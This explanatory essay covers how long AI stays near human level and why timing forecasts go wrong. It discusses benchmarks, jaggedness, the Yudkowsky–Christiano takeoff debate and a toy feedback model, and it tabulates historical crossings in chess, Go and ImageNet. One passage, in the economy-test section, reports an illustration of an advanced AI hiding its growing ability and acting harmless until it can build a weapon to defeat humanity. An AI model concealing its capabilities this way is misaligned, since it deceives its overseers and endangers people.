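# How long AI stays near human level, and why predictions of AI timing go wrong

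## What is the near-human range, and what would it mean to lag behind?

The near-human range is the range of ability from a weak but competent person to the best people, on one task or many. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been in this range for several years, doing a good deal of office work passably. Most of these AI systems are large language models, which developers train first to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks on a computer.

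AI has so far caught up with people on some tasks and not on others, rather than passing them all at once. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists among AI's recent results a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Yet in April 2026 MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95%. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), experienced workers graded AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from their own lines of work. The models did at least a minimally sufficient job, with no human edits, on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks.

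Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at a well-educated adult. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring the system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which some people expected to take hours to months and others expected to take years. It overlaps with the near-human range, but the range starts lower, at the weak but competent person, and ends at the best person, while takeoff continues to superintelligence.

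### Entry and exit

Entry is the date when AI first reaches the bottom of the range, and exit is the date when it first passes the top. For a single scored task, anyone can read both dates off a chart after choosing the edges of the range, though that choice matters more than it seems.

Suppose that on some test, weak but competent people score 40, average people 60, the average expert 75 and the best person alive 90. Suppose also that the best AI system scores 30 at the start of 2020, and that the top AI score then rises by ten points a year.

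| Bottom edge | Top edge | Entry | Exit | Time in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but competent (40) | Best person (90) | 2021 | 2026 | 5 years |
| Average person (60) | Best person (90) | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years |
| Weak but competent (40) | Average expert (75) | 2021 | mid-2024 | 3.5 years |
| Average person (60) | Average expert (75) | 2023 | mid-2024 | 1.5 years |

Every row covers the same machines. Two people who agree on every score could still disagree by a factor of three about how long AI took to cross the near-human range, if they used different rows.

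Researchers usually get such scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* combines many benchmarks into one scale and places groups of people on it alongside the models. On technical and scientific tests, the average person scores 0.55, experts in the field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Experts are therefore halfway between the average person and top performers, so timing AI's progress only up to expert level leaves out half of that range. These positions are rough, since most of the human groups' positions are based on two to four scores each.

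The near-human range can also be defined by percentiles. A 2024 Google DeepMind scale, described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), calls a general system "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" only when it outperforms everyone. A system leaves the near-human range at that last level. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks set a lower bar for "superhuman" in a scheme that Erika Johnson described for UC San Diego. Their tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs of a kind that few humans achieve. Since a few humans do achieve them, the tier sits at the top of the near-human range, not past it.

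The bottom edge is hard to date because hardly anyone records when programs reach it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks, people tested programs only against experts. For the board game Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) can date beginner-level play only to sometime before 1987, so it gives the time from then to superhuman play in 2017 as "more than 30 years".

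Human performance is also a moving target, according to Genewein and colleagues, because better tools and textbooks make people more capable. In the extreme case, they add, humans could match any AI by using it. AI will leave the near-human range later if we compare it with people as they work today, AI tools included, than if we compare it with people working without those tools.

### Years, computing power, or share of tasks

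Most people think of the length of the near-human range in calendar time, which is also the measure that matters to anyone planning a career or a law. But the range's length in years depends heavily on how much companies spend. Measuring it in computing power removes some of that dependence.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it. Genewein and colleagues calculate its growth rate from three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make the same computation about three times as effective. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth per year. At the rounded rate, effective compute grows 100,000-fold during the five-year passage on the invented test. If spending on hardware levels off, the other two factors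 multiply to 4.5 a year, and the same 100,000-fold growth takes between seven and eight years, about one and a half times as long.

This helps only if ability increases with effective compute in some regular way. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether, as compute grows exponentially, ability grows linearly over time, exponentially, or somewhere in between.

The share of tasks inside the range at a given date is the share on which AI is at least as good as a weak but competent person and not yet better than the best. Mertens and colleagues come close to measuring this. Their graders scored each output from 1 to 9, where 7 means minimally sufficient and usable as it stands, 8 means average quality and 9 means superior. For tasks that take a person an hour, their fitted curves imply that about 63% of outputs earned at least a 7, about 52% at least an 8 and about 28% a 9. A little over a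 third were therefore good enough to use but not superior. The figures pool more than 40 models, some of them small or old, so the best models did better. "Superior" also means better than an average worker, which is a much lower standard than better than the best person in the field.

The share of tasks on which AI is in the near-human range rises when AI enters the range from below on one task and falls when AI moves above it on another, so it could stay at 40% for a decade while almost every task in it changed. The share can therefore mislead in a way that a measure of how long AI stays in the range can't.

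### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means that an AI system is superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts. AI improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into a number. Take a system's score x on a task, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

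z = (x − μ) / σ

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. That gives z = 1.99, about the top 3% of a strong field. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, so z = −1.02, about the bottom 16%. The model was therefore near the top of the near-human range in mathematics and near the bottom in visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored z = 2.29 in mathematics and z = 0.47 on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues define a model's "jaggedness index" as the standard deviation of its z-scores, which fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. Two tasks are only enough for a worked example, but it shows that AI can catch up in a weak area within a single model generation.

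An average score hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence, weighted them equally, and defined AGI as a score of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since passed, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. No person has a profile like that, so it is hard to match a score of 57% to any person's level of ability.

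Whether AI is near human level also depends on the length of the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an early comparison on AI research tasks. The top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo expects this pattern to hold generally. He argues that by the time an AI system can match experts on tasks of a given length, it will be far better than any human on tasks a hundredth as long. If he is right, AI will rise above the near-human range on short tasks well before it has properly entered that range on long ones.

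A general system therefore enters and leaves the near-human range separately for each task, and giving a single date for the whole system requires a rule for combining them. Some rules can give absurd results. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used all 38 of its benchmarks, the average person came out as more capable than the experts, because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that were hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken hard science exams. The group removed eight benchmarks to get a sensible order, but this also removed much of the evidence on where AI trailed ordinary people.

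The AI policy analyst Helen Toner argued in 2026 that the term AGI has broken down for this reason. When AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI, the differences between the definitions hardly mattered. Now it meets some and falls well short of others, and some serious people say AGI has been achieved while others think it is a decade away. Much of that disagreement is about which tasks count, and better measurement won't settle that question.

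### Behind whom?

"Lagging" can refer to people, to newer AI systems, or to what everyone expected AI to do to the economy.

AI lags behind people when it does the same work less well, judged by the same standard. The freelance projects are a clear example. One reason for such failures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that simple errors can derail AI systems partway through a project with many steps. Whether AI lags depends on the standard as much as on the work. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the tasks AI finishes four times out of five are only about a quarter as long as the tasks it finishes half the time. Two employers may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system if only one of them can check every result.

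An AI system can also lag behind its successors. GPT-4 scored 27% on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5 scored 57% two years later, though GPT-4 itself had not got worse. A system can even fall behind newer ones of equal ability because they are cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a billion-dollar job would cost about $15,000 after eight years. Falling behind newer systems in either way doesn't imply falling behind people, since a model three generations old might still write better than most of them.

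Finally, AI can lag behind expectations in its economic effect, which depends on more than ability. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens warns against treating the success rates from the MIT study as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate. The researchers gave the models all the information each task required, which real workplaces often can't do. A system could match good professionals on a test and still change little in the firms that bought it. A system somewhat worse than people might also spread widely if it cost a thousandth as much.

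### Arrival, duration and forecasts

When AI reaches the near-human range and how long it stays there are separate questions. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will enter the range in 2030 and leave it in 2035, but it actually enters in 2022 and leaves in 2027. Both predicted dates are eight years late, but the predicted stay of five years is correct. Another forecaster might correctly predict entry in 2022 but expect exit in 2023, and so be badly wrong about everything that depends on how long AI stays in the range.

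Many published forecasts are unclear about which quantity they predict. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted when "powerful AI" would arrive and described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the prediction and could not tell whether the date marked the arrival of the geniuses or the start of a range of ability in which the geniuses come later, possibly by years.

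A probabilistic forecast gives the chances of an event happening by different dates, rather than a single predicted year. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey that collected such forecasts for 32 AI milestones. Experts estimated the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They also estimated the chance that AI would reach the milestone by a fixed year, such as 2026.

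Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they call 70% likely will occur. If they give the years by which they think an event has a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened, the true date will fall between those years about eight times in ten. Forecasters are overconfident if their probabilities are too extreme or their ranges too narrow, for example if their 10%-to-90% ranges contain the true date only four times in ten. A single outcome rarely shows overconfidence, because things with a 10% chance do happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since a range of a hundred years is easy to get right.

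Forecast ranges are often too narrow because they account for only some sources of error. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab projects that AI will reach the level of top performers around October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028. That range accounts for error in the trend line, but not for uncertainty about where the top performers stand or whether progress will continue at its recent pace.

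## Why did some expect a quick passage through the human range and others a slow one?

People were arguing about how quickly AI would pass through the human range long before any AI had entered it on general work. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected that some system would go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or less. Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the transition would take years, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in a long online chat. Both men thought AI would end up far more capable than people, but they disagreed about how it would get there.

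### Einstein and the village idiot

Yudkowsky's blog post *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes two lines that he drew in lectures. The first runs from "village idiot" to "Einstein", which is how intelligence looks to people who only deal with other people. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues a long way to the right. Yudkowsky puts the two humans so close together because their brains have the same parts. Einstein might have had a few small genetic improvements, but a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from the village idiot's.

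The post is about how to picture intelligence and gives no dates. But its picture suggests that if AI moves along the second line at a roughly steady speed, it will spend a long time below the village idiot and almost no time between him and Einstein.

If the human range is narrow, AI will pass through it quickly even if progress never speeds up. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but the second tripling crosses most of the human range.

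The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's second line at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about brains the size of planets. But the two men may have had different scales in mind. Yudkowsky's line measures differences in brain design. On a scale of ability to solve physics problems, the village idiot would be next to the chimpanzee at zero and Einstein would be far to the right.

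Neither scale shows how long AI will take to get from one level to the other, because that depends on how much work developers have to do. Even a small difference between two brains could be very hard to find and copy.

### Feedback

Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting speed was that AI would take over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued decades earlier that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes the passage.

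Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains the idea with compound interest. A friend who spends everything he earns agrees to invest, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and then spends the $500 too. Over a century he would collect $50,000 in interest. If he reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would end up with about $1.3 million.

*Hard Takeoff*, which Yudkowsky posted the same week, puts the contrast into equations. If ability y grows at a constant rate m, then y = mt. If ability feeds its own growth, then dy/dt = my, and y grows as e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that human brains, which hardly change, had already produced roughly exponential growth in knowledge. Once the research was done by computers that were themselves improving, he expected that either improvements would stop leading to more improvements and progress would peter out, or the AI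 would "go FOOM", his word for a very rapid rise far past human ability. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he thought AI was unlikely to hit this "soft takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky defended this view against the economist Robin Hanson, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and then in person in 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local change, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical version of this scenario, in which a small team builds the system with very little computing power and no one finds it impressive until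 shortly before the end.

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* replied that there is no keyhole, because m can take any value. At m = 0.03 a year, ability doubles in 23 years, and at m = 1 it doubles in about eight months. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while saying that nobody could predict its course mathematically. He answered that human timescales cover a narrow range, and that most of the speeds an AI might have are far slower or far faster. But AI starts out at human speed. As a commenter pointed out, people do all the early work on it, and for some time afterwards it still relies on them to build its parts. Yudkowsky's guess would be fair for a process with no such starting point, but for AI he needed a reason why it would leave human speed abruptly.

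In 2021 Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation. After 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost nothing if the factor is 0.999 but become about 22 million if it is 1.001. A tiny change in the pile can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or grows, and he thought self-improving AI would work the same way.

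The reactor shows that a smooth change in a design can have a sharp effect, but not that the effect will be quick, because that also depends on how long a generation takes. Neutron generations take a small fraction of a second. If each one took a month, growth by a factor of 1.001 per generation would double the number of neutrons in about 58 years.

Alexander objected to the comparison for a different reason. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI can keep any improvement it finds, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is already over the threshold. This includes an AI with the abilities of one clever human, who might need years for each breakthrough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* added that people in an economy, unlike neutrons, can choose whether to feed the reaction. A 10% gain in productivity might be enough to set off a chain reaction if every office worker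 had to spend all day making better computer tools, but they mostly use the gain for something else.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in 2021, argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. The essay also argues that investors have good reason to fund the slightly worse one. If it is worth raising a certain sum for an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum six months earlier for one that could merely transform it.

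In the 2021 chat he applied this to the human range. He expected AI in any given field to become steadily more useful until its output was comparable to people's. He guessed that doubling its impact from there would take about a year rather than weeks. He said AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

Christiano's most precise argument is about AI research. If human researchers double the ability of AI systems once a year, an AI that could do the same without them would be as fast as they are, and from then on it would contribute more than they do. A takeoff in hours requires AI to contribute almost nothing until it is already extremely fast. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, when a system that took a year would already have caught up. Yudkowsky rejected the terms of the question because he didn't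 think anyone could measure "the speed of AI progress" well enough to say when AI and people were equally fast. Christiano suggested some measures, such as how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task falls, but Yudkowsky doubted that they tracked anything important.

In the "slow" takeoff Christiano imagined, AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. Richard Ngo remarks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even this is much faster than any mainstream view. According to Alexander, Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

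### Does 95% of the technology have 95% of the effect?

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he thought it might come only hours earlier and do very little. A precursor with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year before Bitcoin. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they haven't made a tenth of the progress needed to reach the Moon.

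Yudkowsky gave another version of this in a later conversation with Christiano and Cotra, when he compared GPT-3, the 2020 language model, to a self-driving car that is almost worthless because it does well in only 99% of road situations. Some arithmetic supports him. If a journey contains 100 separate situations, a car that handles each correctly 99% of the time will complete about 37% of its journeys without a mistake, and at 99.9% it will complete about 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore turns an almost worthless car into a nearly usable one. Christiano thought the problem with GPT-3 was simply that it was still "really dumb".

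He also said that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about shares of technology. He argued that if some AI can FOOM in a day, then an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first. The Bitcoin and chimpanzee examples don't rebut this version of the argument. To rebut it, Yudkowsky would have to show that ability itself jumps, with no system in between that improves itself at a moderate speed.

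According to Christiano, big jumps do occur, and they are common when few people have been working on something, because a well-funded team can then make easy improvements that nobody else has tried. He thought this was what happened when DeepMind took up Go. Once an industry is spending huge sums, most of the easy improvements have already been made. The Wright brothers' plane was a sudden invention, but planes had to get much better before they mattered, and by then many people were building them.

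The atomic bomb is the best example on Yudkowsky's side. Christiano conceded that it was more sudden than almost any other technology, but pointed out that it took years and tens of billions of dollars. Christiano seems to have the stronger case on this point, because the rapid growth in spending on AI hardware has made it harder for a small group to find a large, cheap improvement that everyone else has missed. It could still happen, though, and one such improvement would be enough for Yudkowsky to be right.

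There is a similar disagreement about whether AI can do part of AI research. Alexander describes research as a product of human and AI labour, in which better AI means fewer human hours per breakthrough. The number of hours will reach 0.001 before it reaches zero, and that last step changes very little. Yudkowsky could reply that any AI able to do two-thirds of groundbreaking research can do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because in some laboratories interns probably do a lot of the work and still need the professor for the hard parts. This is a good objection, and an AI that speeds up only part of the work will leave people as the bottleneck for a while, which makes the passage slower.

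### Chimpanzees and humans

The two sides argued most about the example of human evolution. According to Alexander, going from a rhesus monkey to a chimpanzee took about a fourfold increase in the number of neurons, and nothing dramatic followed. Going from a chimpanzee to a human took about another fourfold increase and led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. AI developers increase the size of their models by much larger factors. Perhaps most of those increases will change little, like the first step, and one will greatly expand what AI can do, like the second.

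Alexander also converts this into a timescale for AI. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research, from 1955 to when he wrote, is about one year. He calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and it shouldn't be used as an estimate. It does show that evolution had many intermediate forms, such as *Homo erectus*, and that the whole series could still look sudden if it happened faster.

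Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for the life they lead, not for doing science, so a small change that would have made them far better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and will take such a change as soon as they find it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to have a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would never have gone without one long enough to see such a jump.

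Yudkowsky replied that the jump is informative whatever caused it. A fairly small number of genes turned an animal that was good at a few things into one that could learn to build nuclear reactors. Some design for general intelligence therefore lies a short step away from designs that lack it, and AI researchers could stumble on it as evolution did. This counts in his favour, but it leaves open how near today's systems are to such a step and whether they will gain generality while they are still weak. Christiano expected them to, because generality is so useful that developers would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. Yudkowsky found this plausible but thought it didn't show what would happen when someone then used a hundred times as much computing power.

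Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to the analogy on other grounds. Humans differ from chimpanzees largely because of language and the culture that accumulates through it, and Vinding argues that going from none of this to some of it can happen only once. AI systems that learn from human writing already start with much of that culture. If Vinding is right, the chimpanzee comparison greatly exaggerates what another increase in intelligence would do.

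In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed only that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" a critical threshold. The comparison is also limited, though neither man dwelt on this, because the jump ends at the bottom of the human range. It might be evidence that AI will enter the range suddenly, but it can't show how long AI will take to get from there to Einstein. To argue that this will be quick, Yudkowsky needs either a short distance between the village idiot and Einstein or strong feedback.

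### A test that uses the world economy

Christiano proposed a way to find out who was right. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. So he expected several years of growth far faster than any in history before output first doubled in a single year.

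Yudkowsky expected economic output to stay on its usual path until an AI ended the world. He thought regulators would keep most of AI's early benefits out of the economy. For example, an AI might learn to drive perfectly, but the world could end before regulators approved self-driving cars. Advanced systems might also hide what they can do. In Alexander's illustration, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to act harmless for a year, while its real ability rises smoothly without people noticing.

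Christiano's test is useful because anyone can check it, but it is a poor guide to how long AI stays near human level. If AI spent ten years in the near-human range while businesses adopted it slowly, and superintelligence then doubled output in a year, the takeoff would count as fast despite the long stay. If weaker systems doubled output over four years, and AI then crossed the near-human range in six months, the takeoff would count as slow.

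### A toy model

A simple model helps to separate the two reasons for expecting a quick passage. Let x be AI's ability, with x = 0 at the bottom of the human range and x = W at the top. Ability grows at the rate

dx/dt = v·e^(ax)

where v is the speed of progress when AI enters the range, and a is the strength of the feedback from ability to further progress. Each small step dx takes a time of dx/(v·e^(ax)). Adding up these steps from 0 to W gives the time in the range:

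T = (1 − e^(−aW)) / (av)

Without feedback, a is zero and the time is W/v. The average person and the top performers were about four points apart on the combined benchmark scale described earlier, so W = 4 is a reasonable width to try. The table uses a speed of v = 1 point a year, chosen only for convenience.

| Width of the range | No feedback (a = 0) | Moderate feedback (a = 0.5) | Strong feedback (a = 2) |
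|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0.1 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| W = 1 | 1 year | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| W = 4 | 4 years | 1.7 years | 0.5 years |
| W = 10 | 10 years | 2.0 years | 0.5 years |

The top row shows the village-idiot argument, that AI crosses a narrow enough range in weeks whether or not it improves itself. The right-hand column shows the FOOM argument, that the width hardly matters once the range is fairly wide.

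Christiano's view fits the middle column surprisingly well. With a = 0.5, the speed of progress doubles after one year, then after another six months, then after another three, much like the sequence he described in 2021, so he was not assuming weak feedback. The middle column reaches infinite ability after two years, which only means that the model breaks down before then. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky made the same caveat about dy/dt = e^y, which is this model with v and a both equal to 1.

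If W = 4 and v = 1, AI crosses the human range in four weeks only if a is about 13, which means its speed doubles every time it crosses a little over 1% of the range. A passage that quick therefore requires extraordinary feedback, a much narrower range, or a sudden jump in speed, perhaps because someone runs a new design on a large stock of existing computers.

Even with strong feedback, most of the passage would seem slow. At a = 2 and W = 4, AI spends about five of the six months in the first quarter of the range and crosses the last quarter in around nine hours. Someone who watched only the first few months could easily conclude there was nothing to worry about.

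The value of a depends on how much more AI contributes to research as it improves, and how much harder the remaining improvements get to find. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats these as "optimization power" and "recalcitrance". According to *Superintelligence 6*, he argues that optimization power grows faster and faster once AI does most of the research, while recalcitrance does not grow much, so AI goes from human level to superintelligence within "minutes to years". That range is wide enough to include both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's predictions.

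*The Curve of Capability* argues for much weaker returns. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of ability, just as a chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling. If so, AI has to double what it puts into research for every further step. If its growing ability is just enough to produce that doubling, a is zero, and if it produces less, a is negative. At a = −0.5 and W = 4, the passage takes almost 13 years.

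Most of the dispute is therefore about a and W, but drawing a better line can't settle W, because W depends on the scale used to measure ability. If we replace x with z = 1 − e^(−ax), the same AI progresses at a constant rate of av and the human range is never more than one unit wide, yet the AI still leaves the range on the same day. The same history can be described as a wide range with strong feedback or a narrow range with none. To say which description is right, we first have to choose a scale for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

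The model also assumes that a single kind of AI passes through the whole human range, which Yudkowsky did not assume. In 2021 he wrote that people might first build systems unlike humans, and that these might "hang around for a few years". He added that if GPT-3 counted as one of them, that period had already begun. He was most confident about what would happen after AI was well above human level. On this view, years of near-human language models don't refute him, because a different design could still end the period abruptly.

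But this also means that his 2021 position implies very little about how long the near-human period lasts. Christiano complained that a theory which allowed for almost anything beforehand shouldn't get credit for whatever happened. The 2008 picture of Einstein beside the village idiot is easier to check. Programs that play chess or Go do no AI research, so a is zero for them. The time they took to go from weak play to champion level therefore depends only on the width of the human range and the speed of progress.

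## How long did earlier AI systems take to cross the human range?

Earlier AI systems usually took decades to cross the human range, though programs that classify photographs took only about three years. Most of the figures come from short case studies published around 2020 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. For each task, its researchers looked for the date when a machine first matched a human beginner and the date when one first surpassed the best people. They used looser definitions where the records were poor.

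| Task | Bottom edge | Top edge | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Top-ranked player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (video game) | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below the average eye doctor, 1996 | Level with eight eye doctors, 2016 | 20 |
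| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Only the chess and Go rows clearly run from a beginner to past the best person alive.

### Games

Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts their results. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest rating any person has reached at 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played at about 800, though AI Impacts found only poorly sourced figures for it. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but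 one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

Yudkowsky's 2008 picture put the village idiot and Einstein close together on a line of intelligence, which suggests that AI would take much longer to reach the village idiot than to go from there to Einstein. In chess, almost the reverse happened. Programs were never worse than a human beginner, but they took 49 years to reach champion level, gaining about 43 rating points a year. In Yudkowsky's defence, his line compared brains, and much of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes from practice.

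The evidence on draughts is much weaker. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that it played at beginner level, partly from a story that the program raised IBM's share price. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. He then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever beating him.

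The end date for Go rests on two results. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games are too few to settle who was better, but by October a new version was winning 89 of 100 games against the May version. AI Impacts reasons that if the May version could beat Ke Jie even 11% of the time, the October version would beat him more than half the time.

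StarCraft is a war game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner-level play to the original game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The paper takes its end date from the sequel, StarCraft II, at which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018. Korzekwa labels this "superhuman" in one row of the results, but the evidence supports only a high professional level. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players in October 2019. HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* reported that 50 to 100 people could still beat it.

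Poker took about as long. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* finds that programs for limit Texas hold 'em, a version with fixed bet sizes, went from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. They took 18 years to cross roughly the top half of the human range.

### Photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the usual test, a person or program gives five guesses at what a photograph shows, choosing from a thousand categories. The error rate is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong.

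AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the bottom of the human range on five of the researchers' friends, who took the test with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, or an error rate of 19%. For the top of the range, it used an earlier study in which two people had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. The better of the two had an error rate of 5.1%.

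The best program in the 2010 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reached 15.3%, making it the first contest entry to beat the median friend. Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014, and a Microsoft system reached 4.5% in 2015, just ahead of the trained person. AI therefore took three years to cross the human range, from 2012 to 2015.

Both edges depend on very few people. The worst of the five friends had an error rate of 26%, which the 2011 winner roughly matched, while the best had 11%, which GoogLeNet had clearly beaten by 2014. Picking a different friend could therefore have made the crossing last anywhere from one year to four. At the top edge, the trained person labelled only 1,500 images, so the 5.1% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, which is more than the 4.5% system's lead. But Microsoft reached an error rate of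 3.6% by the end of 2015, so the date for passing this one person is probably right. Hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, so nobody knows how well a very talented person could do.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same contest but treats a 5.1% error rate as average human performance. It starts the human range at about twice that rate, which programs reached in 2013, and ends it at about half, which they reached in 2017, so the crossing took four years. Programs crossed this range far more quickly than the human range in chess, whichever start and end points we use.

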